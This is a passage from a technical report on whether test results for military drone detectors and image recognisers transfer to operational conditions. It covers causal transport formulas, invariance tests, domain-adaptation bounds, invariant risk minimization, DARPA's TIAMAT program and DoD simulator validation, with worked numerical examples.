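Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with stand-in variables using a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York. If age determines how patients respond, the results for each age group may carry over. But if the researchers instead recorded language skill, which is merely correlated with age, the results for each skill level may not carry over, because New Yorkers at a given level may be older or younger than Angelenos at the same level.

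Distance is a stand-in of this kind. Suppose a detector finds 90% of drones that are at least 20 pixels wide and 50% of smaller ones, at any site. At site A, which has a long lens, 87.5% of the drones that are 1 km away reach 20 pixels. At site B, with a short lens, only 12.5% do. The detection rates at 1 km are

- site A: 0.875 × 90 + 0.125 × 50 = 85%
- site B: 0.125 × 90 + 0.875 × 50 = 55%

although the detector responds to a given image in the same way at both.

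Pearl and Bareinboim also prove that two different diagrams can fit exactly the same data but require different calculations. More runs on the same range will not settle which diagram is right if the records omit the variable that distinguishes them. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that their method demands a lot of knowledge. In the extreme case, an evaluator who cannot rule out a difference in any of the mechanisms has to put a square on every variable, and then nothing from the tests carries over.

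### The transport formula

Let y be the outcome, here a detection, and z the chosen variables. P stands for probabilities in the test environment and P* for those in the operational environment. By the ordinary rules of probability, the detection rate on missions is the average of the rates under each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs:

P*(y) = Σ P*(y|z) P*(z)

where the sum runs over all values of z. This is always true but of little use before fielding, since nobody has measured P*(y|z), the detection rate on missions under condition z. If z blocks every path from a square to the outcome, that rate equals the one from the tests, P(y|z). Substituting it gives the simplest transport formula:

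P*(y) = Σ P(y|z) P*(z)

This is the same reweighting as for the drone batteries in Alaska, and it relies on two assumptions. First, z must account for every difference between tests and missions that affects the outcome. Second, the tests must include every value of z that occurs on missions, because otherwise they can't provide P(y|z) for the missing values.

A hypothetical drone detector shows how the formula works. Testers sort each run by visibility, defined by how many pixels the drone covers in the image and its contrast. Snow is a separate class because falling flakes fill the image with moving specks. On the range, the detector found 170 of 200 drones, or 85%. Planners expect visibility to be worse on missions, with snow a tenth of the time. It never snowed during the range tests.

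| Visibility | Found on the range | Rate | Share of range runs | Share on missions | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 114 of 120 | 95% | 60% | 30% | 28.5 |
| Medium | 48 of 60 | 80% | 30% | 40% | 32.0 |
| Low | 8 of 20 | 40% | 10% | 20% | 8.0 |
| Snow | not tested | unknown | 0% | 10% | 0 to 10 |

The tested classes contribute 68.5 percentage points to the operational detection rate. In snow, which was not tested, the detector might find no drones or all of them, so the operational rate lies between 68.5% and 78.5%. Even the upper bound is below the 85% measured on the test range. These figures do not yet account for sampling error, which is largest in the low class because it had only 20 runs.

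The estimate would be 76% (68.5 divided by the 90% of missions without snow) only if the detector did as well in snow as it does on average in the other classes, and no test supports that. The expected shares are also uncertain. If 10% of missions had low visibility instead of high, the estimate would drop by 0.1 × (95 − 40) = 5.5 points.

Suppose the enemy camouflages its drones. Grey paint that lowers their contrast moves some of them from the high class to the medium or low one. The formula still works if the planners update the shares. But a pattern that breaks up the drone's outline might confuse the network without changing the drone's size or average contrast. In the diagram, such a pattern adds a square that points directly to detection.

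Suppose the pattern reduces the rates from 95%, 80% and 40% to 80%, 50% and 20%. The tested classes now contribute 24 + 20 + 4 = 48 points, so the true rate is between 48% and 58%. The formula still gives 68.5% to 78.5% because its inputs have not changed. As with the sunshades at Fort Irwin, the remedy is to test the new pattern and record it, which here makes it part of z. If half the enemy's drones then carried the pattern in all weathers, the estimate would be about 58% to 68%.

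Classes that are too broad can cause a similar error even without new camouflage. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, considers a system in which several yes-or-no conditions together determine the outcome in the same way everywhere. It proves that a summary such as the number of conditions present does not necessarily transfer. When exactly one condition is present, the success rate can lie anywhere between the rates for the worst and best single conditions.

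The medium class might contain such a mixture. Suppose that in its 60 range runs the detector found 36 of 40 small, sharp drones and 12 of 20 large, hazy ones, or 80% overall. If nine in ten medium-visibility drones on missions are large and hazy, the detection rate there is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60 = 63%, and the class contributes about 25 percentage points instead of 32.

The system itself may also affect z. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's medical examples, a drug changes a marker in the body that influences the disease, so the correct weights come from the marker levels in people who take the drug. Likewise, if a detector makes the camera zoom in on suspicious specks, it changes the number of pixels on the target. The planners then need the shares for missions with the detector switched on, which they cannot get from old footage taken with an ordinary camera.

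Finally, a set of variables may be enough for one outcome but not for another. *ARENA* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI agent that defends computer networks. After a legitimate change in how the network data were represented, the agent still detected every attack. But its grounding score, a measure of how well the evidence supports its findings, fell by 0.40 because the agent failed to connect records from different tables. An evaluator who looked only at detections would have concluded that the change did no harm. Similarly, a drone detector needs separate checks for finding a drone and for locating it accurately enough to aim at.

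### Testing invariance at several sites

Results from two or more sites can show that a variable is not invariant. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. For every possible set of recorded variables, including the empty set, the evaluator tests whether the outcome has the same distribution at every site when the variables in the set are equal. The evaluator then reports the variables that all the passing sets have in common.

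If testers recorded distance and pixels over enough runs, they would find that 75% of all drones at site A and 25% at site B reach 20 pixels.

| Variables held equal | Rate at site A | Rate at site B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 60% | no |
| distance (1 km) | 85% | 55% | no |
| pixels (20 or more / fewer) | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | yes |
| distance and pixels | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | yes |

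The only variable that both passing sets contain is pixels, so the procedure reports pixels.

With real data, the test for each set can give the wrong result by chance. One version of the procedure fits a single model to the data from all sites and checks whether its average error is the same at each site. For outcomes such as "found" or "missed", the model can be a logistic regression, which predicts a probability.

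Peters and colleagues test sets of variables for invariance and keep only the variables common to every set that passes. They prove that, with at least 95% probability, all the variables kept belong to the true invariant set, such as the set of all direct causes of the outcome. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the true set passes with at least 95% probability. When it passes, any variable common to all passing sets must be in it.

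This guarantee protects against including a variable that does not belong, but not against omitting one that does, which is the more dangerous error when transferring test results. If the sites are too similar, even the empty set passes and the procedure returns no variables. When it does return some, they may be too few to make performance invariant. An evaluator should therefore take z from one of the sets that passed, using the causal diagram to choose among them.

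The procedure also assumes that the mechanism behind the outcome is the same at every site. The outline-breaking camouflage would violate this assumption. If the enemy pattern appeared unrecorded at one test site, the set of pixels and contrast should fail the test, which would be a useful warning. But comparing test sites cannot reveal the problem if the pattern appears only on missions.

More than one set of variables can be invariant. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that, if the sites differ in enough ways, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects. Adding distance to a set that contains pixels is harmless, except that it divides the data further. Adding an effect of detection, such as whether the operator turned to look at the drone, would make the comparison invalid. Patel also points out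 that invariance has meaning only for conditions that occur at all the sites, so agreement between two desert ranges provides no evidence about snow.

The procedure also has practical problems. The number of sets doubles with each additional variable, so 7 variables give 128 sets and 20 give more than a million. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that the procedure can have limited statistical power with moderate amounts of data, meaning that it often misses real differences. The tests can also detect differences that aren't real. In Patel's simulations, two natural designs for a flexible test rejected invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The design Patel selected was better but still rejected too many. A team that uses such a test should first try it on simulated data where the right answer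 is known.

### How much data a comparison needs

Suppose the 20 low-visibility runs of the invented detector came from two sites, and it found 5 of 10 drones at one and 3 of 10 at the other. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.65, so the results are compatible with equal performance, but also with a difference of 20 or even 50 percentage points.

If the true rates were 50% and 30%, a comparison with ten runs at each site would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about one time in 20. Testers would need more than 90 runs at each site for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A statement that the sites "showed no significant difference" means little unless it includes how large a difference the test could have detected.

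A missed difference matters more in a class that makes up a larger share of missions. Low visibility makes up 20% of missions, so an error of 20 percentage points in its rate shifts the operational estimate by 4 points. The same error in the medium class, which makes up 40% of missions, shifts the estimate by 8 points. An evaluator can determine in advance how large a shift would change the decision and put the extra runs where they reduce the risk most.

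de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans (2024), in *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference*, point out that tests which hold many variables equal have little power against a wide range of possible differences. They test a single average instead. Their method is for models of treatment effects, but the idea can be adapted to the detector. Suppose a third site provides 100 runs:

| Visibility | Earlier rate | Found at the third site | Expected at the earlier rate |
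|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 27 of 30 | 28.5 |
| Medium | 80% | 25 of 40 | 32.0 |
| Low | 40% | 8 of 30 | 12.0 |
| All | | 60 of 100 | 72.5 |

The difference from the earlier results is not statistically significant at the 5% level in any single class. Across all classes, the detector found 12.5 fewer drones than the transport formula predicts. The p-value, which allows for chance in both sets of runs, is about 0.03. This is fair evidence that something unrecorded differs at the third site. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but ten passes by the same drone on one afternoon provide less evidence than ten on different days. Differences may also not show up in the total, because better results in one class can cancel worse ones in another.

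### When only part of a result has to transfer

Full invariance is often more than a decision requires. A force choosing between two versions of the software may only need to know which is better and by how much. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) defines a weaker condition for such choices, called effect-invariance. It requires the average difference an option makes to be the same in every environment for given values of the chosen variables, even if overall performance changes.

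In their example, the outcome is

Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise

where e is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, X is a recorded condition and U an unrecorded one. T is 1 if someone applies a treatment and 0 if not. The term 2e raises the outcome by 2 in one environment and lowers it by 2 in the other, so the outcome is not invariant given X. But the treatment always adds 1 + X. On simulated data, a test rejected full invariance (p = 0.01) and did not reject effect-invariance (p = 0.64). Here effect-invariance is known to hold because the equation builds it in. With field data, a p-value of 0.64 could also mean that there were too few runs.

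Suppose a new version of the drone detector's software raises the detection rate from 80% to 90% at one site and from 55% to 65% at another, under the same recorded conditions. If this ten-point gain is effect-invariant, a commander at a third site should prefer the new version. But if that site needs a detector that finds at least 70% of drones, the commander still doesn't know whether the new version is good enough. A constant gain is also implausible over a wide range of conditions, because a detector that already finds 95% of drones cannot improve by ten points.

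An even weaker condition is that the same option is best everywhere, even if the size of its advantage varies. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that this is not sufficient for their guarantees about new environments. The condition might be enough to choose between two cameras of equal price, but not to judge whether a better camera is worth twice the money.

Evaluators can also relax the requirement so that only the average under given conditions has to match, not the whole distribution. This makes no difference for a result that is either "found" or "missed", because the average determines the distribution. It does matter for the time a detector takes to raise an alarm. For example, the average might be 2 seconds at both sites, while one alarm in 20 takes more than 3 seconds at the first site and more than 15 at the second. The average transfers, but the crew at the second site may still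 get some warnings too late.

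## What learned invariance and transfer learning can guarantee

Comparing sites by pixels on target or contrast works only for conditions that testers thought to record. A recogniser works from raw images and may respond to many things missing from the test records. Machine-learning researchers have tried to prove limits on how much worse a model can do in a new environment, and to train networks that find invariant features by themselves.

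### The Ben-David bound

The best-known result is a bound proved by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether an image contains a vehicle:

operational error ≤ test error + d/2 + λ

Test error is the share of wrong answers in the test environment. The other two terms depend on the class of models the developer could have chosen, such as all networks with a certain architecture.

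The distance d measures how much the disagreement rate between two models from this class can change from one environment to the other. For example, if two models disagree on 10% of test images and 30% of operational images, the gap is 20 percentage points. The distance d is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. Estimating it requires images from both environments but no labels (correct answers), because which model is right does not matter.

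In practice, the evaluator trains another classifier to tell test images from operational ones. If it gets 30% of each kind wrong, the estimate of d/2 is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes of classifiers. A less accurate one makes the environments look closer than they are, so the estimate may be too low for a strict guarantee.

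The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two environments that any single model can achieve. Suppose 10% of images in each environment show a hull under a tarpaulin. On the range these are plywood decoys, and in the theatre they are real vehicles that look exactly the same. A model gives the same answer to the same image, so it must be wrong about the tarpaulins in one environment or the other, and λ is at least 0.10. The distance can still be zero, because the images themselves don't differ.

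Measuring λ requires labelled operational data, because an evaluator would have to know which tarpaulins in the theatre cover real vehicles. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this term "nonestimable". An evaluator who had a representative set of labelled operational images could count the recogniser's errors on them and would hardly need the bound.

When the evaluator estimates d from samples, the bound needs a further term for sampling error:

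4 √((2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each environment, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which every possible labelling can be reproduced by at least one model in the class.

Suppose a recogniser makes errors on 5% of test images, and the environments are very similar, with d/2 = 0.04 and λ = 0.02. The evaluator has 10,000 images from each environment, a simple class of models with D = 10, and wants 95% confidence:

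| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Test error | 0.05 |
| Estimated d/2 | 0.04 |
| Sampling error | 0.57 |
| λ (assumed) | 0.02 |
| Bound on operational error | 0.68 |

The operational error is at most 68%, but this bound is useless because tossing a coin would give an error of 50%. Reducing the sampling term to 0.05 would require about 2 million images from each environment, or roughly 350 billion for a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for modern networks.

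More images do not help if the environments really look different. If a classifier can tell desert images from snowy ones, mislabelling only 2% of each, the bound's divergence term, d/2, is 0.96 and the bound exceeds 100%. A recogniser that ignores the ground might still work perfectly well in snow, but testers cannot establish that from the bound.

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) criticises a version of the bound in which the actual models' disagreement takes the place of the worst-case distance. If λ is zero, this version reduces to

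operational error ≤ test error + |operational error − test error|

which holds for any two numbers and so provides no information about the field. The bound is more useful as a checklist. It shows that a good test score and a small distance are not enough, and that someone also has to justify the assumption that the same images mean the same things in both places.

### Making two environments look alike

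Many transfer methods try to reduce the distance. They train a network to turn images into features from which a classifier cannot tell the two environments apart, while keeping the test error low. However, *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that changing the features also changes λ.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) describes how matching features across environments can fail. Suppose half the images in each environment contain a vehicle. A network could give desert vehicles the same features as empty snowy roads, and empty desert roads the same features as vehicles in snow. The distance between the environments would then be zero, and the error on desert test images could also be zero, yet the recogniser would get every snowy image wrong. With these features λ is 1, but nobody could tell without labelled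 images from the snow.

A better algorithm cannot avoid the problem in general. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that a learner with labelled test data and unlabelled operational data has no guarantee of success if the evaluator knows only that the images in the two environments are similar and that the same image always has the same label in both. There is also no guarantee if the evaluator knows only that the labels are consistent in this way and that some model works well in both environments.

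One of their examples uses a single measurement and a class of models that answer "yes" below some threshold. In a version with 200 numbered positions, the test cases all lie at odd positions, where the correct answer is "no", and the operational cases all lie at even positions, where it is "yes". No position has two different answers. Threshold models can barely distinguish the two distributions, with d/2 = 0.01. A model that always answers "no" makes no errors in the test and is wrong every time in the field.

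This is an artificial case, but real images have a similar problem. Two images are almost never identical, so assuming that identical images have the same label has little practical effect. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show that reweighting test cases to resemble unlabelled operational ones can greatly improve results on one task and badly worsen them on another, even when the available data cannot distinguish the two tasks. Reweighting by pixels and contrast is safer if the two assumptions behind the transport formula hold.

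### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 as a way to learn features whose link to the correct answer stays the same across environments. IRM resembles invariant causal prediction, except that a network constructs the variables instead of choosing them from a list.

Suppose a recogniser has to distinguish tanks from trucks, and each kind makes up half the vehicles. It can use a vehicle's shape or the background, because the tanks usually stand on sand and the trucks on grass. The table shows how often each cue points to the right answer:

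| Cue | Range A | Range B | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Background | 95% | 85% | 10% |

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization) pools the data from both ranges and minimises the average error. The background predicts the right answer 90% of the time across the ranges, so the network relies on it when the cues conflict. On the mission, where most of the tanks stand on grass, the background predicts the right answer only 10% of the time.

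Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, set out how IRM works:

1. Divide the model into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a few numbers, and a predictor, which turns those numbers into an answer.
2. For a given extractor, find the best predictor at each range.
3. Accept the extractor only if one predictor is best at every range.
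4. Among the accepted extractors, choose the one with the lowest total error.

If the extractor outputs the background, the best predictor puts the probability of a tank, given sand, at 95% at range A and 85% at range B. No single predictor is best at both ranges, so IRM rejects this extractor. IRM accepts an extractor that outputs shape, because the correct probability given shape is 80% at both ranges. This works only if the predictor gives probabilities. With yes-or-no answers, "sand means tank" would be the best rule at both ranges, and IRM would accept the background extractor.

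Searching through all extractors and predictors is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed an approximation called IRMv1. It trains the network to minimise

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + μ (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

where the sum runs over the ranges. Φ is the network's output, and Rₑ is its average loss at range e, a score that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The factor w makes the network more or less confident. If the slope is zero at every range, changing the confidence would not help at any of them. The developer chooses the weight μ.

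A network that uses only the background, with 90% confidence, has a slope of −0.11 at range A, where it is too cautious, and +0.11 at range B, where it is too confident. A network that uses only shape, with 80% confidence, has a slope of zero at both ranges. Without the penalty, the background network has the lower total loss, 0.65 against 1.00. With the penalty, the shape network has the lower total loss once μ exceeds about 15.

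Even perfect invariance does not mean good performance. As Yoshida and Slavakis note, a model that answers at random behaves the same everywhere.

### What critics found in 2020

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that, in their linear model, IRM needs more training environments than there are dimensions in which misleading cues vary. If the cues vary in ten dimensions, a developer would need at least eleven sufficiently different ranges.

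Suppose, for example, that the background and the direction of shadows are both misleading cues, with strengths of 3 and 1 at range A, and 1 and 3 at range B. A network that adds them gets 4 at both ranges, so the combination looks invariant. On a mission where the strengths are −3 and −1, the sum is −4 and the combination points to the wrong answer. A third range where both strengths are 1 would show that the combination isn't invariant, because the sum there is 2. No weighted sum of these two cues has the same non-zero strength at all three ranges.

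The problem is worse for non-linear models, which include practically all modern image recognisers. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can nearly satisfy the IRMv1 objective in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model in sufficiently different environments. Such a model uses invariant features for images that resemble those from the ranges but relies on misleading cues for other images. A low penalty on the training data cannot rule this out.

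*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested such methods by training models on several image environments and measuring their accuracy in one that had been left out. Across seven datasets, no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Researchers had often reported bigger gains in earlier comparisons, partly because they used different networks and tuned them differently.

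They also stressed that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing which trained version to keep. A contractor who trains 50 versions and keeps the one that scores best at a supposedly unseen range has used that range for selection. The chosen version's score there will probably be too high, so the evaluator needs to test it at another range.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Yoshida and Slavakis have since explained one reason IRMv1 often fails. They prove that, under a smoothness assumption, a low training loss by itself forces the penalty to be low. A large network can often reduce its training loss almost to zero whatever features it uses, so the penalty hardly affects the network.

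Ranges that are too similar also cause problems. If the background in the tank example were right 91% of the time at range A and 89% at range B, μ would have to exceed about 360, instead of 15, for the shape network to beat the background network. If both figures were 90%, no value of μ would be enough.

Their remedy exaggerates the differences between environments. It calculates a penalty for each range and combines the penalties using weights that can be negative. With one possible setting for two ranges, the result is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller, so penalties of 0.04 and 0.02 give 0.06. In their experiments, which included four image datasets, the method consistently outperformed other versions of IRM. But if the two penalties are equal, the formula returns that same figure, so it can't reveal a cue that behaves the same way at both ranges.

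Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, let the penalty weight change during training. One part of the system learns good features while an opposing part increases the penalty. The paper proves that training converges under certain conditions and that the solution balances the two. Neither result limits the error at a new site. In most of their experiments, the new version outperformed an earlier one. They acknowledge that the earlier version generally needs extra conditions to work in unseen environments, partly because training environments aren't diverse enough.

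Dividing the data into separate environments is difficult when conditions change gradually, as daylight does. The method in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) needs only data in the order of collection. A statistical detector tests the claim that the data look like random draws from a single unchanging source, using a series of hypothetical bets against it. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The network learns features that keep the stake from growing while still performing the task.

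Majumdar demonstrates this with a simulated robot whose training examples include small changes in a table's colour, with the aim of coping with much larger changes later. For a drone recogniser, a day's footage in chronological order could help the network learn to ignore the angle of the sun, but it would not help with snow if none fell that day. The 5% is the detector's false-alarm rate and does not limit the recogniser's errors.

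*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a bound for small samples on how much the error in new environments can exceed the training error. One part of the bound depends on how much the model's average error changes when one training environment is replaced by another. That part does not follow, because the proof multiplies the error margin by the number of examples but does not scale the change in average error.

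The other part is sound and depends on the average distance between training and operational environments, measured on a scale from 0 to about 0.83. If no example can have a loss above 1, this part equals 2√2 times that distance. Even a distance of 0.1 allows 28 extra percentage points of error. Zheng says that developers can do nothing about this part without access to operational data during learning. So recent methods may give developers better models, but an evaluator still needs evidence from the field or a well-supported assumption about it.

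### Training with and without operational data

The amount of evidence a transferred model needs depends on the data the developer used to train it. *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) distinguishes domain generalization, in which the developer has no data from the operational environment, from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the developer has only unlabelled operational data. A developer with labelled operational data can also fine-tune the model.

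| Operational data used in training | Evidence needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Trials at sites that played no part in training or selection, and reasons to think the mission resembles them |
| Unlabelled images | A labelled operational sample, to check for errors such as swapped classes |
| Labelled images | A separate labelled operational sample, and new runs of earlier tests that still matter |

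With no operational data, the number of independent sites matters more than the number of images. Suppose a recogniser passes at five sites that the developer never used. If those sites were a random sample of all the places where it might operate, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that it would fail at no more than 45% of such places. Thousands of extra images from the same five sites would not lower that limit. The 45% limit may also be too optimistic, because the sample isn't random. Testers choose sites for convenience, and enemies choose some of the places where forces fight.

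Labelled operational data allow a much more direct approach. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a model trained on a weighted mixture, in which operational error counts for a share α and test error for the rest. They prove that the mixture's error differs from the operational error by at most

(1 − α)(d/2 + λ)

If d/2 + λ is 0.4, giving operational data half the weight leaves a difference of up to 20 percentage points. Giving it 90% of the weight reduces that limit to 4 points. However, if there are only 50 operational images, giving them 90% of the weight would make the network more likely to memorise them. The best weight therefore depends on how many examples there are from each environment and how different the environments are.

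A force with only 400 labelled operational images, far fewer than in the California aircraft study, might use 300 for fine-tuning and keep 100 for the evaluator. If the recogniser gets four of the 100 wrong, its measured error is 4%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 9%, assuming the images are independent and representative. Testing on all 400 would give a narrower but misleading range, because the network was trained on 300 of them. The split must also keep near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of one video, in the same set. Otherwise the network would be tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on.

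Fine-tuning also creates a new version of the software. A recogniser fine-tuned for snow may perform worse in the desert than it did before, so a unit that may return to the desert can no longer use the old desert results as evidence.

### DARPA's TIAMAT program

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds a program that tries to make transfer faster, mainly for robots and vehicles. The program's web page, *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies* (TIAMAT), describes an 18-month phase on transfer between simulators, followed by an 18-month phase on transfer from simulators to real machines. The goal is for a system to adapt to a new environment within a day instead of weeks or months.

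TIAMAT's developers train on many crude simulators and make limited use of realistic ones, whereas the usual approach is to build a simulator that is as realistic as possible. Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Abstraction to Reality* that "semantic anchors" connect these simulators through rules or concepts that keep their meaning across environments, such as a traffic law or the fact that a door provides access. A door might be a coloured square in one simulator, a detailed image in another and a damaged steel hatch in the real building, but the robot should recognise it as a way through in each case.

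Speed is a major argument for crude simulators. DARPA says that training in realistic ones can take months or years, and Noorani and colleagues point to the Air Force's 24-hour planning window. They also argue that a system trained in one realistic simulator may adapt too closely to that simulator's physics, including its errors. Training in varied simulators makes it harder for the system to rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. Even the most detailed simulator cannot predict exactly how an adversary will act.

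But a crude simulator leaves out details that may decide whether a machine works. If the simulator doesn't model heat, a drone won't learn to land before it overheats, however many versions of the simulator it trains in. Realism is particularly valuable for control, where friction or a slight delay in a motor can make a robot fall. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a method that improves realism by measuring the real robot. The researchers moved several of a robot's joints at once through sweeps of varying size, recorded the motion and adjusted the simulator's parameters to fit. They analysed three four-legged robots, including one whose manufacturer allowed only limited access to its internal controls, and used the method on several others.

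The two approaches suit different tasks. A robot may need only a coarse map to learn that a bridge crosses a river, but it needs better simulated physics to learn to balance on a muddy slope. An anchor also relies on an assumption of invariance, which can partly fail. The meaning of "bridge" may be the same everywhere, but a robot still has to recognise a bridge under snow and notice if its middle section is missing. If it recognises 60% of bridges and then chooses the right route 95% of the time, it succeeds in only 57% of cases.

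TIAMAT has two competitions. In one, robots search unfamiliar places for objects and report each object's location. The first phase is in simulation, where teams have an hour to explore new indoor and outdoor environments before they receive the scored task. In the second phase, teams have eight hours to practise and make adjustments with a real four-legged robot at an undisclosed location. The other competition, the Indy Autonomous Challenge, uses self-driving racing cars.

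DARPA originally planned to cut six teams to three after the first phase, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Solicits Proposals for Creating Improved Autonomy Transfer Techniques*, but Noorani and colleagues give 14 teams in total. In September 2024, UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, announced a $2.8 million award to a team it leads (UMIACS, 2024). If the first phase began around then, it would have ended in about March 2026, and the second would last until about September 2027. DARPA's description of the program contains no competition results, so there is no public score for judging its theory about crude simulators.

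Noorani and colleagues list likely measures for the simulated phase, including how many objects a robot correctly identifies, how accurately it locates them and how long it takes to adapt. In the second phase, the organisers plan to measure the difference between performance in simulation and on the real robot. A small difference would be encouraging, but it would come from one robot at one location. A commander elsewhere would need to know how often the system fails under local conditions, including the worst it is likely to meet.

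Rapid adaptation makes that harder to establish, because the version used on the mission may be only a few hours old. If a unit has 24 hours and spends eight on adaptation, the remaining 16 allow 32 live trials of half an hour each. Even if the robot succeeds in all 32, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 9%, and the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

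## Checking a simulator against live trials and combining their results

A unit may have time for only a few dozen live trials, while a simulator can run thousands of cases overnight. The simulated results are evidence about the field only if someone has measured how far they differ from the real system's results. An evaluator can then use the live trials to correct the simulated ones.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

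The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires a simulator to be verified, validated and accredited before testers rely on it. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as checking that the software does what its designers intended, and validation as checking that it represents the real system accurately. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose.

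Suppose the designers of an infrared simulator want haze to halve a drone's contrast every kilometre. If a bug makes the software halve it every mile, the simulator fails verification. If the software works as designed but real haze halves the contrast every 600 metres, the simulator fails validation. A simulator that passes both checks for daytime flights may still be unsuitable for night flights, so accreditation for one does not cover the other.

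DoD recommends nine steps from a handbook by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. Testers first write down the simulator's intended use, choose the outputs to compare and list the conditions that affect them. They then decide how large a difference between simulated and live results they will accept, before estimating how much data they need. If they set this tolerance last, they could choose one that their simulator already meets. Next, they alternate simulation and live testing until the simulator is accurate enough. Finally, they verify the final version, compare it with live data and judge whether it suits the intended use.

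Overall mission success is a poor measure for comparing a simulator with live trials, because live tests rarely provide enough missions to estimate it. DoD suggests narrower measures, such as the range at which an aircraft is detected. If no live data exist yet, testers can compare the simulator with another model or with expert judgement, but these are weaker standards. More simulator runs cannot make up for a lack of knowledge, for example when intelligence agencies know little about a foreign missile.

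Stricter rules apply when simulated results replace live data that an operational or live-fire test would otherwise require. These rules are in DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.102), which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual appears to still be in force. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists it on its page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, records no replacement for the manual's parent instruction.

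Under the manual, testers must validate a simulator for the intended evaluation and the relevant region of the operating envelope before anyone may accredit it. The service's operational test agency accredits simulators for operational tests, and DoD wants programmes to keep predicting, testing live and refining the simulator as the system matures. For major programmes, DOT&E reviews the validation plans and reports. It has fewer resources for these reviews since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a significant reduction of the office in May 2025 (Everstine, *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office*).

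### Where to place the live trials

Testers can use the simulator to decide where live trials would be most informative. They first run it on inputs spread evenly over the whole range of conditions. DoD's rule of thumb is at least ten runs per factor. They then fit a metamodel, a simpler statistical model that predicts the simulator's output without running it again. The more strongly an input affects the output, the more live data it needs.

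Suppose a simulated drone detector finds the following shares of drones:

| Width of the drone in pixels | Found in simulation |
|---|---|
| 40 | 96% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 10 | 40% |

If the real detector needs two more pixels than the simulated one for the same performance, the simulator's error is about 9 percentage points between 10 and 20 pixels, but only about 0.2 points between 30 and 40. Most of the live trials should therefore use small drones, if missions include enough of them to affect the result.

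This method can find only the sensitivities that the programmers built in. A simulator that does not model heat, like some of the crude ones that DARPA favours for training in TIAMAT, will show no effect from temperature. Testers should therefore reserve some live trials for conditions that worry the engineers but make no difference in the simulator, such as a long flight on a hot afternoon.

DoD also wants live trials to match simulated runs as closely as possible. A trial on the range can differ from the plan, so it helps to rerun the simulator afterwards with the actual wind and distance. Otherwise, part of the apparent sim-to-real gap may come from comparing two different situations.

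A good choice of conditions also reduces the number of runs. In one of DoD's examples, a test of a laser that protects helicopters from infrared missiles has four factors with two levels and one with three. That makes 48 combinations, although DoD puts the number at 162. About 34 runs give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of any factor or pair of factors that is twice the standard deviation of the random variation. Smaller effects require far more runs. In another of DoD's examples, a 5-metre change in a missile's average miss distance matters, and the standard deviation of individual misses is 10 metres. That effect is a quarter as large relative to the random variation, so detecting it takes about 16 times as many runs, or more than 500.

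### The Mk 48 torpedo

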